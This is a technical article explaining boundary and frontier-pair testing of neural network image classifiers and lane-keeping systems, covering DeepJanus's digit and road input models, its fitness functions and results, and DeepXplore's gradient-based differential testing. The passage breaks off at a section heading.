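# Generating boundary test inputs for deep neural networks when no input model exists

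## Boundary inputs, frontier pairs and models of the input domain

Boundary testing concentrates on the inputs at which a program should switch from one behaviour to another. Testers have long used it on ordinary programs. More recently, researchers have adapted it to deep neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a developer. Most of that work concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. The system under test is the trained network or the larger system that contains it.

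### Boundaries in ordinary software

Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, explain the technique with a registration form that accepts a login of 6 to 15 characters. The rule splits lengths into too short (0 to 5), acceptable (6 to 15) and too long (16 and up). The program should treat every length within a group alike, so a tester gains little by trying 9, 10 and 11. The lengths worth trying are 5, 6, 15 and 16, along with the empty login. If the developer wrote "reject if the length is less than 5" instead of 6, a five-character login would expose the defect because the program would wrongly accept it, whereas a ten-character login would be accepted with or without the defect.

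Edge values can miss some mistakes. If logins must have at least 6 characters but the code rejects only those with exactly 5, it handles lengths 5 and 6 correctly, and the tester needs a shorter login, such as one with 4 characters, to find the mistake. Hamburg and Roman list ten ways to get the lower-limit comparison wrong, and testing lengths 5 and 6 catches eight of them.

The login rule states its own limits. Where no specification does so, a tester can look for boundaries from the outside, as Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto (2022), in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, do. They search for two inputs that lie close together and produce outputs that lie far apart. Their running example is a small function that turns a number of bytes into readable text: 999,949 gives "999.9 kB" and 999,950 gives "1.0 MB". They score a pair of inputs a and b by a quotient,

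$$PDQ(a,b)=\frac{d_o(P(a),P(b))}{d_i(a,b)}$$

where P(a) is the program's output on a, and d_o and d_i measure the distance between outputs and between inputs. Take the difference in text length as the output distance. The inputs 99,949 and 99,950 give "99.9 kB" and "100.0 kB", one character apart, and score 1. Widen the pair to 99,949 and 99,951 and the score drops to 0.5, so the search prefers the tighter pair. Treating a boundary as a pair of neighbours turns out to suit neural networks much better than the login method does.

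### Why the login method fails on images

The login method depends on an ordering in which, if two lengths belong to the same group, every length between them does too. Hamburg and Roman add that the basic technique does not readily apply to inputs with several variables. Images have many variables and no such ordering. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 grey pixels (28 by 28), each with a brightness from 0 to 255, which allows about 10<sup>1888</sup> possible pictures. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,528 numbers. No requirements document gives the range of pixel values that make a 5, and "between" has no useful meaning for images. The average of two 5s in different parts of the frame shows both overlaid and may not be a digit at all. *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026) describes milder forms of these problems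 in ordinary programs with large or highly structured inputs and incomplete specifications.

Nearly all of those possible pictures look like static. Meaningful images fill a minuscule fraction of the space (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020, *SINVAD*), and nobody can say exactly where that fraction begins and ends. An ordinary program can reject invalid inputs, as a square-root function does when it raises an error for a negative number, but a neural network accepts any array of the right size. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car and still returns the name of an animal. A search over all pixel arrays will therefore find a lot of odd behaviour on inputs that the network would never receive in use.

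### Confidences and the decision boundary

A classifier assigns each class a confidence, a number between 0 and 1, and the confidences add up to 1. The class with the highest confidence is the network's answer. A small change to the input image shifts the confidences, and a large enough change gives another class the highest one. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two or more classes tie for the highest confidence.

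*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif et al., 2025) defines a boundary input as a single input for which the classifier gives several classes equal or nearly equal confidence. A frontier pair is two similar inputs, one that the system under test handles correctly and one that it does not. The term comes from *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020), which presents DeepJanus, a test generator built to find such pairs. The invented confidences below show the difference, using images that a person would all read as a 5.

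| Image | Confidence in 5 | Confidence in 6 | Network's answer | Confidence margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.47 | 5 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.79 |
| C, nearly identical to B | 0.31 | 0.65 | 6 | −0.34 |

Image A is a boundary input because the network classifies it correctly by only a narrow confidence margin. Images B and C form a frontier pair, but neither is a boundary input because the network classifies both by a wide margin, B correctly and C incorrectly.

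The last column holds the confidence margin, which is the confidence in the expected class minus the highest confidence in any other class. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, write it as

$$\sigma_{\text{expected}}(x)-\max_{i\neq \text{expected}}\sigma_i(x)$$

where σ<sub>i</sub>(x) is the confidence in class i for the image x. A positive margin means a correct answer, zero means a tie, and a negative margin means a misclassification. A related measure is easy to confuse with it. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, screen their starting images by the gap between the highest and second-highest confidence, whichever classes those are. That gap never falls below zero. For image C it is 0.34, and the number alone gives no hint that the answer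 is wrong.

Confidences change continuously with the pixels, so gradually blending image B into image C must take the margin from 0.79 through zero to −0.34. A boundary input therefore lies between the two members of the pair. A boundary input does not, however, guarantee a frontier pair. Close to image A there are pictures that the network classifies as a 6, but the nearest one a search finds may really look like a 6, or like nothing in particular. Any classifier that uses more than one of its classes has a decision boundary, so finding it is not evidence of a defect. Riccio and Tonella argue that the boundary's location is what matters. A good digit classifier starts to fail only where the 5 has become unrecognisable or could pass for another digit, while a poor one fails on 5s that anybody can read.

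### Validity, label preservation and the oracle

A tester needs to know the right answer to decide whether a network has failed. The rule or mechanism that supplies this answer is called the oracle, and *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) ranks automating it among the most significant challenges in software testing. The written rule is the oracle for the login form. A newly generated image has no label, so most generators start from a seed, an image whose class is already known, make small changes to it, and assume that its class stays the same. If the network then assigns the changed image to a different class, the generator records a failure.

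The seed's label may no longer be correct for the changed image, and the image may no longer belong to the domain at all. Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if human experts recognise it as part of the domain and can confidently give it one of the domain's labels. Validity is less strict than realism. A digitally altered dog can look very unnatural and still be valid for an animal classifier, as long as people see an animal. Label preservation is narrower than validity and requires that people still assign the changed image to its seed's class.

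Take a seed that everyone reads as a 5, and three altered versions that the network all classifies as a 6.

- **Valid, still a 5.** The lower curve has become a little rounder, and people still see a 5. The network is wrong, and the image reveals a fault.
- **Valid, now a 6.** The changes have closed the lower curve into a loop, and people see a 6. The network is right. The mistake lies in the oracle, which still has 5 as the correct answer.
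- **Not a digit.** The strokes have broken up into blotches. No answer from 0 to 9 would be correct, so the answer 6 is no evidence about how well the network classifies digits.

An oracle that relies on the seed's label counts three failures here, where a person would count one. It can also miss real faults. If the network had classified the closed-up digit as a 5, the oracle would have accepted that answer.

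Boundary testing is especially prone to this problem because a search that moves an image of a 5 towards the network's border with 6 often also moves it towards the point where people become unsure which digit it is. Studies with human assessors have since measured how often the generated images remain valid, and the rates vary considerably between generators and data sets.

In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) use two oracles that need no labels. With a single network, they count a failure when its prediction for the changed image differs from its prediction for the original. With two networks, they count a failure when the two predictions for the same image differ. They treat a changed prediction as a sign of excessive sensitivity rather than a definite error, and they are right to be cautious, since the image itself may have changed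 class. A disagreement between two networks is stronger evidence in one respect, because at least one of them must be wrong if the image has a single right answer.

### Three places to make changes

To keep its images valid, a generator must be careful about what it alters. The most controlled option is an input model, which explicitly describes an input with a few adjustable parameters that a program can turn into the concrete input. DeepJanus uses one model for digits and another for roads. The digit model represents a digit as a chain of smooth curves, each shaped by a few control points. Moving a control point bends the stroke, and graphics software then draws the result as a 28 by 28 image. In the road model, a few points along the centre line define a road for a simulated car, and explicit rules forbid roads that cross themselves. Small changes to the parameters leave strokes smooth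 and roads drivable, so the results tend to remain plausible.

However, someone has to build the input model. This is standard practice in automotive and aerospace engineering, but Weißl and colleagues observe that no such model is normally available for ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs. A model of dog photographs, for example, would need parameters for breed, pose, fur, lighting and background, and a program that could turn them into a convincing picture.

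Without an input model, a search can change pixels directly, which requires only a seed image. But small pixel changes keep the search close to that seed, and Riccio and Tonella consider the resulting corruptions more relevant to security testing, where an attacker might add them on purpose, than to testing how a system copes in ordinary use.

The remaining place is the latent vector of a learned image generator. The generator is a second neural network, trained on many example pictures to turn a list of numbers into an image. This list is the latent vector, and all possible lists form the latent space. In a variational autoencoder, one common design, an encoder compresses a picture into a latent vector and a decoder turns the vector back into a picture. The vector is usually much shorter than the list of pixels, and similar pictures have vectors that are close together. A small step in latent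 space can therefore thicken a stroke or tilt a digit, while a small random change to the pixels would only add specks.

A generator of this kind is itself a model of the domain. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, describe the latent space as an implicit model that the network has learned from the data, and they give it the same role as a hand-built model in conventional model-based testing. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, also distinguish handcrafted domain models from implicit ones. Photographs therefore lack only an explicit input model. An engineer can inspect a road model and add a rule to it, but nobody chooses which visible feature each number in a latent space controls, and the training pictures largely determine what the generator can produce.

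Byun and Rayadurgam also ran a small experiment that shows how far an implicit model can be trusted. Their generator built each digit from 32 latent numbers and a requested class, which served as the expected label. The classifier under test had scored 99.15% on MNIST's validation images. They sampled latent vectors at random and had to generate 300,256 digits, which took about six minutes, to collect 1,000 that the classifier did not assign to the requested class. They then spent 28 minutes inspecting those 1,000 by eye and found that 663 were real faults. The others either confused people too or had the wrong label, so about a third of the apparent failures were not evidence against the classifier.

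Random sampling also used about 300 images for each apparent failure. Many generators instead use evolutionary search, which works equally well on model parameters, pixels or latent vectors. The program starts with a population of candidates, such as twenty slightly altered copies of a seed's latent vector. It turns each into an image, runs the system under test on it, and computes a fitness function, which scores how close the candidate is to the goal. The confidence margin can serve as this score, with lower values being better. The program keeps the best candidates and replaces the rest through mutation, which adds small random numbers to a vector, and crossover, which joins the first part of one vector to the remainder of another. Over several rounds, the best margin might fall from 0.79 to 0.52, then 0.11, then −0.03, where the negative value means that the image is misclassified. To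 find a boundary input instead, the program minimises the margin's distance from zero. If there are two goals, such as a low margin and a close resemblance to the seed, candidates have no single ranking. The algorithm then favours each candidate for which no other is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. Since a population can cluster in one small region, some algorithms also reward candidates for differing from solutions already found.

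The fitness function determines which boundary the search looks for. An untargeted search accepts any class other than the seed's, while a targeted search aims for one particular class, such as 6 for a seed that shows a 5. Merabishvili and colleagues judge that targeted search usually takes fewer samples in high-dimensional spaces.

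## DeepJanus: searching for frontier pairs with a model of digits and roads

DeepJanus finds frontier pairs by altering an input model. Riccio and Tonella published it in 2020, and they wanted pairs for a reason that came from safety engineering. Under ISO/PAS 21448, a standard for assisted and autonomous driving, developers should identify unsafe situations and demonstrate that these are sufficiently implausible. Earlier model-based generators for driving software, such as AsFault, searched for extreme roads that would make a car fail as often as possible. But a car that leaves its lane on a sharply twisting road might also leave it on a much gentler one, and a list of extreme failures doesn't show whether it would, so DeepJanus searches for the point where failures begin.

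Riccio and Tonella call the set of all frontier pairs the system's frontier of behaviours. A system passes their check if all the failing inputs on its frontier are invalid, which for a lane-keeping car means roads that no engineer would build. They also expect the correctly handled input in each pair to keep the failing one close to sensible inputs, whereas a search for single failures can end up far from any input the system will receive in use.

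### Turning digits into curves and points into roads

To alter a handwritten digit, DeepJanus first converts its pixels into a drawing made of curves, using the open-source tracing program Potrace. Selinger (2003) describes how the program works in *Potrace*. The program needs a black-and-white picture, so each grey pixel of an MNIST digit must first be turned black or white. It then follows the edges between black and white pixels until it returns to its starting point, which gives a closed path around each patch of ink and each hole. It discards paths that enclose only a few pixels as specks. It fits each remaining path with a polygon that has as few sides as possible, then rounds the polygon into smooth curves, leaving a corner only where the angle is sharp enough.

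The resulting curves follow the outline of the ink rather than the path of the pen. Each piece of the outline is a cubic Bézier curve, which four points define:

$$z(t)=(1-t)^3z_0+3t(1-t)^2z_1+3t^2(1-t)z_2+t^3z_3$$

As t runs from 0 to 1, the formula traces the curve from its start z<sub>0</sub> to its end z<sub>3</sub>. The control points z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> usually lie off the curve and pull it towards them. Suppose the ends are at (0, 0) and (6, 0) and the control points are at (2, 4) and (4, 4). At t = 0.5, the curve passes through (3, 3). Raising the first control point by 0.4 lifts that point by 0.15 and leaves both ends unchanged. The outline bulges slightly, and no stray pixels appear.

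Standard graphics libraries then redraw the altered outline as a grey image for the classifier. Converting to an outline and back loses some information, because the drawing software produces the new grey edges, not the original scan. Selinger also warns that no tracing program works well on very small bitmaps, such as screen lettering about ten pixels high. He expects decent results for scanned handwriting at moderate resolutions, and MNIST digits fall between these two cases.

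The road model runs in BeamNG, a driving simulator with realistic physics. Here a test input is an entire drive. The network under test receives a stream of images from a simulated camera on the car and returns a steering angle for each, with the task of keeping the car in the right-hand lane. Riccio and Tonella vary only the shape of the road. Every road is plain asphalt with two lanes of fixed width and grass on both sides, and the weather is always clear daytime. The model represents a road as a short list of control points along its centre line. A Catmull-Rom spline draws a smooth curve through these points, and the simulator builds the road surface along it.

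The model also requires that the drive start and end at different points, that the road fit inside a square of fixed size, and that the road not cross itself. None of these rules limits how sharply the road may bend, which affects the results below.

### The search, step by step

Each individual in DeepJanus's population is a pair of inputs, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub>. The search begins with seeds that the system under test handles correctly. It copies each seed twice and mutates one of the copies, so a new pair consists of an original and a slightly altered version. For digits, the population has 100 pairs and evolves for 4,000 generations. For roads, where every evaluation requires a simulated drive, it has 12 pairs and evolves for 100 generations. In each generation, DeepJanus does the following:

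1. It chooses parents by comparing pairs two at a time and taking the better one.
2. It copies each parent and mutates one of the copy's two members.
3. It replaces some of the existing pairs with fresh ones that start from other seeds.
4. It runs the system under test on the inputs and gives every pair two fitness scores.
5. It considers each pair that crosses the frontier for an archive, which holds the results.
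6. It keeps the best pairs from the old and new ones together, so that the population returns to its original size.

The comparisons in steps 1 and 6 follow NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm for searches with more than one goal. It puts all the pairs that no other pair beats outright into a first group, then forms a second group from the remaining pairs in the same way, and so on. A pair from an earlier group wins against a pair from a later one. Within a group, the pair whose scores have fewer close neighbours wins, which keeps the population from clustering around a single compromise between the goals.

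A mutation moves one point of the model. For a digit, DeepJanus picks a start, end or control point at random and shifts it by a distance drawn uniformly from 0.01 to 0.6. For a road, it shifts a control point by between 1 and 6. *XMutant* (2025), which presents a later generator and uses DeepJanus as a baseline, adds that the direction is also random, chosen from all angles for a digit and from the two directions perpendicular to the road for a road. DeepJanus uses the network's confidences only after the mutation, to select which of the changed pairs survive.

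DeepJanus then checks the mutated input. A road must still obey the three rules. In both domains, the redrawn input must also differ from its parent and from the other member of its pair, because a tiny shift of a control point can disappear when the software turns the outline back into pixels. If a check fails, DeepJanus mutates again until the input passes.

### Getting a pair across the frontier

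One of the two fitness functions measures how close a pair is to the frontier. It relies on an evaluation of each member that is positive when the system behaves correctly and negative when it does not. For digits, this evaluation is the confidence margin. DeepJanus multiplies the two evaluations and tries to make the result as small as possible:

$$f_2(x)=\begin{cases}\text{eval}(m_1)\cdot\text{eval}(m_2) & \text{if the product is positive}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

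The table works this through for five invented pairs that started from an image of a 5.

| Position of the pair | Margin of m<sub>1</sub> | Margin of m<sub>2</sub> | Product | f<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classified correctly, far inside the frontier | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Both classified correctly, one close to the frontier | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Across the frontier, by very little | 0.79 | −0.02 | −0.016 | −1 |
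| Across the frontier, by a lot | 0.79 | −0.90 | −0.711 | −1 |
| Both misclassified, beyond the frontier | −0.34 | −0.50 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

While both images are classified as a 5, lowering either margin lowers the score, so selection favours pairs in which one image is close to misclassification. When that image crosses the frontier and is misclassified, the margins have different signs and the score drops to −1, the best possible value. If the other image is misclassified too, both margins are negative, so their product is positive again and the pair loses its advantage.

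The constant −1 also stops the search from moving pairs away from the boundary between right and wrong answers. If DeepJanus minimised the plain product, the fourth pair would score −0.711, better than the third pair's −0.016. The search would then drive the two images towards a confident right answer and a confident wrong one. With the constant, both pairs score the same.

For roads, DeepJanus evaluates each drive by the smallest value of w/2 − d, where w is the lane's width and d is the car's distance from the lane's centre. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays at most 0.5 metres from the centre scores 1.5, and one that strays up to 2.3 metres scores −0.3. Two similar roads with those scores form a frontier pair. Because d is measured from the car's centre of mass, the wheels on one side are already well over the line when the score reaches zero.

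### Bringing the members together and spreading the pairs out

Once a pair is across the frontier, f<sub>2</sub> gives no reason to improve it further. A pair made of a neat 5 and a shapeless blotch gets −1, exactly like a pair of nearly identical 5s. The other fitness function, which DeepJanus tries to make as large as possible, tells such pairs apart:

$$f_1(x)=\text{spars}(x,A)-k\cdot\text{dist}(m_1,m_2)$$

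The last term is the distance between the pair's two members, multiplied by a constant k. For digits, the distance is the Euclidean distance between the images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. For roads, it is a weighted edit distance, which measures how much one road's sequence of points and angles has to change to become the other's.

The first term is the pair's sparseness, its distance from the nearest pair in the archive A. To measure the distance between pairs x and y, DeepJanus averages the distance between their first members and the distance between their second members. It then repeats this with the members of y swapped and uses the smaller average, because the order within a pair should not matter.

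Suppose that three pairs have all crossed the frontier, so their f<sub>2</sub> values are equal, and that k is 0.1, the value Riccio and Tonella used for digits. Pair P has a sparseness of 5 and its members are 8 apart, so its f<sub>1</sub> is 5 − 0.8 = 4.2. Pair Q has the same sparseness, but its members are only 1 apart, so its f<sub>1</sub> is 4.9 and it beats P. Pair R has a sparseness of 6 and its members are 8 apart, so its f<sub>1</sub> is 5.2. It beats Q even though its members are much farther apart.

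Small values of k therefore give diversity most of the weight. With k = 1, Q would beat R by 4 to −2. Riccio and Tonella recommend lowering k below 1 when preliminary runs find few distinct pairs, and they used values as low as 0.01 for roads. At such settings, f<sub>1</sub> alone would accept many loose pairs.

The archive also favours tight pairs. When DeepJanus finds a new pair on the frontier, it measures the distance to the nearest archived pair. If this exceeds a threshold, 4 for digits and 35 for roads, the new pair enters the archive. Otherwise, DeepJanus keeps only the pair whose members are closer together. The archived pairs therefore differ from each other, and each is the tightest that the search has found in its neighbourhood. The lower the threshold, the more pairs the archive holds and the more finely they are spaced along the frontier. Riccio and Tonella suggest choosing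 the threshold by measuring the smallest distance within a random set of diverse inputs, starting a little above that, and adjusting until the archive has the desired size.

The emphasis on diversity comes from novelty search. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that a fitness function can steer a search away from the goal it measures, because steps that look like progress may lead to a dead end. They propose rewarding novelty alone, whereas DeepJanus keeps its goal and rewards novelty as well. Riccio and Tonella included sparseness after preliminary runs without it got stuck and covered only a tiny part of the frontier. The archive also serves as a memory. Without one, a population searching for novelty can cycle between regions, because a region it has left counts as new again when it returns.

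DeepJanus measures novelty by the distance between inputs, whereas novelty search usually rewards new behaviour. Two pairs that both show a 5 being mistaken for a 6 count as diverse if their pixels differ enough. The search is untargeted, and neither fitness function gives extra reward when the classifier mistakes a 5 for a class it hasn't already mistaken a 5 for.

Step 3 of the loop, which Riccio and Tonella call repopulation, also guards against getting stuck. DeepJanus removes pairs whose seed already has a descendant in the archive and starts new ones from seeds that do not. Repopulation stops once every seed has produced an archived pair. In Riccio and Tonella's earlier preprint, repopulation instead replaces a random number of the worst-ranked pairs, up to 10 for digits and 2 for roads, and continues with randomly chosen seeds after all of them have succeeded.

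### Strong and weak systems

Riccio and Tonella trained a strong and a weak version of each system to test whether the frontier reflects the system's quality. Both digit classifiers had the same design and the same 60,000 training images. The strong one reached 99.11% accuracy on MNIST's test images. They made the weak one by cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction during training, from 1 to 0.001. Its accuracy was 84.34%.

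Both lane keepers used the same NVIDIA network design and were trained to imitate the simulator's autopilot, which computes its steering from full knowledge of the road. The weak one was trained only on recordings of the autopilot driving a single wave-shaped road, while the strong one was also trained on data from 30 varied roads. The weak one's fault is realistic, since unrepresentative training data is a common problem in deployed networks.

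To test whether people could read the digits, Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus once for each of the ten digits on each classifier and took the misclassified image from each pair. For each digit, they sorted these images by their distance from a clean printed version, divided them into nine groups and drew one image from each group. This gave 90 images per classifier, ranging from mildly to heavily deformed. Twenty people recruited online each judged nine of the images, plus an easy one as an attention check. They named the digit and rated their confidence from −2 to 2.

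People named the seed's digit for 82 of the 90 images from the weak classifier's frontier and for 69 of the 90 from the strong one's. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.014). Riccio and Tonella predicted this direction, but the strong classifier is far from their ideal of failing only where people fail too, since more than three quarters of the sampled images it got wrong were legible. The search targeted errors, so this proportion does not measure the classifier's general error rate.

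The two classifiers differ more clearly in their confidence ratings. Among the images people read correctly, the average rating was 1.52 for the weak classifier and 0.46 for the strong one. So the weak classifier failed on digits that people found easy, while the strong one failed mostly on digits that people could read but were less sure about.

Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person read it correctly. Under the definitions they adopted two years later, this is closer to label preservation, because the person had to choose the seed's digit for the image to count. The form offered only the digits 0 to 9, with no option for "not a digit", so the 21 images that people read differently may include some that had clearly become another digit and others that were illegible. Only one person judged each image, so any single judgment is rather unreliable.

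Riccio and Tonella used a rule instead of human judgement to decide whether the lane keepers' test roads were valid. American highway guidelines recommend a radius of at least 47 feet (about 14 metres) for a bend with traffic at 15 miles per hour, the car's speed in the simulator. A road was valid if its tightest bend met this limit.

Of the 142 failing roads on the strong lane keeper's frontier, one was valid, and it cleared the limit by less than five inches. For the weak lane keeper, 56 of 229 were valid. The contrast is much sharper than the one for digits, and it fits the intended interpretation well because the strong lane keeper failed almost exclusively on bends that the guidelines advise against, while the weak one also failed on dozens of acceptable roads.

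The weak system's other 173 roads broke the guideline as well, so about three quarters of its frontier roads were of little use as evidence of a fault. The search could produce them because the road model doesn't limit curvature. An engineer could add the guideline as a fourth rule, and every road in the archive would then meet it, but the search would no longer find where a good system starts to fail outside the valid range.

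### The size of the frontier

Riccio and Tonella also wanted a number that would compare two systems without any human judgement. They chose the frontier radius, the average distance between the inputs on the frontier and a simple reference input Ω:

$$\text{radius}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{m\in S}\text{dist}(m,\Omega)$$

For digits, the reference is a 5 in a typeface that resembles handwriting, and for roads it is a straight road. The inner radius uses the correctly handled members of the pairs, and the outer radius uses the failing ones. A larger radius should mean that the system tolerates greater departures from the reference before it fails. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs of DeepJanus on each system, each with a new set of seeds. All the digit seeds were 5s.

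| System | Inner radius | Outer radius |
|---|---|---|
| Strong digit classifier | 10.575 ± 0.188 | 10.597 ± 0.188 |
| Weak digit classifier | 10.284 ± 0.083 | 10.328 ± 0.078 |
| Strong lane keeper | 55.968 ± 1.522 | 57.236 ± 1.753 |
| Weak lane keeper | 52.853 ± 2.220 | 55.565 ± 2.412 |

The strong system has the larger average radius in every comparison. For digits, both differences are significant (p < 0.001). Inputs from DLFuzz, which changes pixels directly, showed no significant difference between the same two classifiers. For roads, the difference in the inner radius is significant (p = 0.018), but the difference in the outer radius is not (p = 0.093) by the 0.05 threshold that Riccio and Tonella use elsewhere in the paper. Their summary that the radius is significantly larger for the strong system holds for three of the four comparisons.

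The differences are also small. The outer radius of the strong digit classifier is only 2.6% larger than that of the weak one, although their accuracies are almost 15 percentage points apart. The choice of reference is probably part of the reason. Any handwritten 5 differs from the typeface's 5 at many pixels even before DeepJanus alters it, and this initial distance is included in both radii. Riccio and Tonella report that other reference inputs led to the same conclusions. Even so, a single radius would be hard to interpret without another system to compare it with, and if two classifiers differed only slightly, one run on each might well rank them in the wrong order.

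People had far less trouble telling the systems apart. In a second survey, with 20 people for each task, Riccio and Tonella showed a digit from the strong classifier's frontier next to one from the weak classifier's and asked which was easier to recognise. For the lane keepers, they asked which of two roads would be easier to drive. Two people judged each comparison. According to their conference talk, both people picked the weak classifier's digit as easier in 77% of cases and the strong classifier's in 4%, and they disagreed in 19%. For roads, the figures were 79%, 9% and 12%.

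The paper's main figures of 95% and 89% exclude the comparisons on which the two people disagreed. Even with those included, the result strongly supports looking at the frontier as well as measuring it. A developer who looks at the frontier can see that a classifier fails on neat 5s, which a radius of 10.3 does not show.

### What the input model contributes

Much of DeepJanus's success depends on the quality of its input models. A digit's outline needs far fewer points than its image has pixels, and a seed road needs only ten points. With so few parameters, random changes have a reasonable chance of altering the digit or road in a meaningful way.

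Smoothness is automatic because a Bézier curve stays smooth wherever its control points go. The background of a digit stays black because the model contains only the ink. The road model also makes some rules easy to check. For example, DeepJanus can use simple geometry to check whether a centre line crosses itself before running a simulation. No comparable test can establish that an array of pixels shows a 5.

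This last limitation applies to the digit model too. Its curves guarantee smooth strokes, but many smooth shapes are not digits. Riccio and Tonella show one misclassified image from the strong classifier's frontier that has a closed upper loop and could pass for a 9, and another that resembles no digit. The digit model has no rule that would have rejected either. The road model is better in this respect, because "drivable" can at least partly be written down as rules.

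An input model also restricts the search to the kinds of variation that its designer included. DeepJanus can change the shape of a road, but it cannot add rain or another car, because its road model has no parameters for weather or traffic. A lane keeper that handles every bend might still fail in fog, and the frontier that DeepJanus finds would not reveal this. An input model can also limit how finely the search can adjust an input. In a later comparison, Weißl and colleagues found that DeepJanus's digits were further from the exact tie between two classes than those from their own generator, and they suspect that changes to a vector drawing are too coarse.

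Finally, each new domain requires more engineering. Besides the input model, a tester has to supply a program that turns it into a concrete input, a mutation that makes sensible changes, a measure of distance between inputs and an evaluation of the system's behaviour. Riccio and Tonella did this for digits and roads, and in their 2022 study they list predicting where a person is looking as a third application. Where engineers already maintain a simulator, much of this work is already done.

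### Why photographs have no comparable model

Riccio and Tonella themselves left DeepJanus out of the experiments on ImageNet photographs when they compared several generators in 2022, because they had not found an effective model for complex images. Weißl and colleagues excluded it from ImageNet for the same reason, and also from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They note that tracing and redrawing cannot produce a suitable model for such pictures.

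Potrace works with black and white, but other programs trace colour images, and the Potrace website links to some of them. The larger obstacle is that an outline holds much less of the information in a photograph than in a handwritten digit. The outline of a handwritten 5 contains nearly everything that makes it a 5, so changing the outline changes the digit in the way that different handwriting might. In a photograph of a dog, most of the information is in shading, texture and the arrangement of parts. Tracing breaks the photograph into a great many patches of colour, and moving a point on one of them only distorts the edge of that patch. To produce a believable new picture, with the dog's head turned or the light moved, thousands of points would have to move together, and nothing in the traced drawing specifies how.

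The problem already appears with house numbers photographed from the street. The same curve model applies because they are digits, but it produces black-and-white shapes that look nothing like the photographs.

A tester could instead build the scene in three dimensions and photograph it with a virtual camera. Riccio and Tonella mention this option and name the game engine Unity as a tool for it. The tester could then turn a dog's head or move the light, so the scene's parameters would be as meaningful as the control points of a road. This could be worth the effort for a system that inspects one type of machine part. But for a classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, somebody would have to model everything from sharks to pizza, with enough variety within each class to stand in for real photographs.

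## DeepXplore and DLFuzz: changing pixels directly

The oldest way to test an image classifier without an input model is to change the pixels of an existing picture. DeepXplore did this in 2017 and DLFuzz in 2018, on ImageNet photographs and handwritten digits. Both tools use the network's weights to calculate which pixels to change, without any description of what a dog or a digit looks like. They differ mainly in how they decide that the network's answer for a changed picture is wrong.

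### Networks as each other's oracle

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) wanted to test networks on visible changes, such as a darker picture. Earlier methods produced adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. The alteration was usually too faint to notice, so the seed's label still applied. After a visible change, somebody would normally have to check the label again.

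DeepXplore avoids that check by testing two or more networks built for the same task. It starts from an unlabelled image that all of them assign to the same class, then changes the image until one network disagrees with the others. It counts the disagreement as a failure, as in the two-network oracle that Duan and colleagues use. Programmers call this differential testing and had long used it to compare other software, such as C compilers. DeepXplore found a steering network that correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

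This oracle cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues expect such mistakes to be rare because developers usually train their networks independently. This reasoning is less convincing for their own digit classifiers, three variants of one design trained on the same images. Disagreements also become harder to find as networks become more alike. When two versions of a small digit network differed by one filter per layer, the search took about 70 steps on average. It took about 616 when their training sets differed by 100 images out of 60,000, and it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps when the sets differed by a single image.

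### Following the gradient

DeepJanus makes random changes and keeps the best results. DeepXplore instead calculates a gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much a small increase in its value would raise a chosen score. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but there the image stays fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The score is

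$$\text{obj}(x)=\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2f_n(x)$$

where F<sub>k</sub>(x)[c] is network k's confidence that image x belongs to the seed's class c, and j is a randomly chosen network that the search tries to make disagree. The constants λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the balance between the terms.

With two networks, A and B, and λ<sub>1</sub> = 1, the first two terms are A's confidence minus B's. Suppose A gives a seed 0.97 for class 5 and B gives it 0.95, a difference of 0.02. Some steps later, the confidences might be 0.90 and 0.41, a difference of 0.49. If B now gives class 6 a confidence of 0.55, the networks disagree and the search moves on to another seed. The image has crossed B's decision boundary but is still on the same side of A's.

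The last term, f<sub>n</sub>(x), is the output of one neuron, a single computing unit inside a network. DeepXplore includes it to increase neuron coverage, a measure that Pei and colleagues introduced. Neuron coverage is the fraction of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. If a picture of a car activates five of a network's eight neurons, coverage is 62.5%. If a picture of a face then activates two of the others, coverage rises to 87.5%. At each step, DeepXplore picks a neuron that no test has activated yet and rewards a higher output from it.

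This measure is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute. Code coverage is almost useless for neural networks because nearly every input runs the same lines. In every network that Pei and colleagues tested, ten random inputs executed all the code but activated no more than 34% of the neurons.

### Brightness, rectangles and dirt

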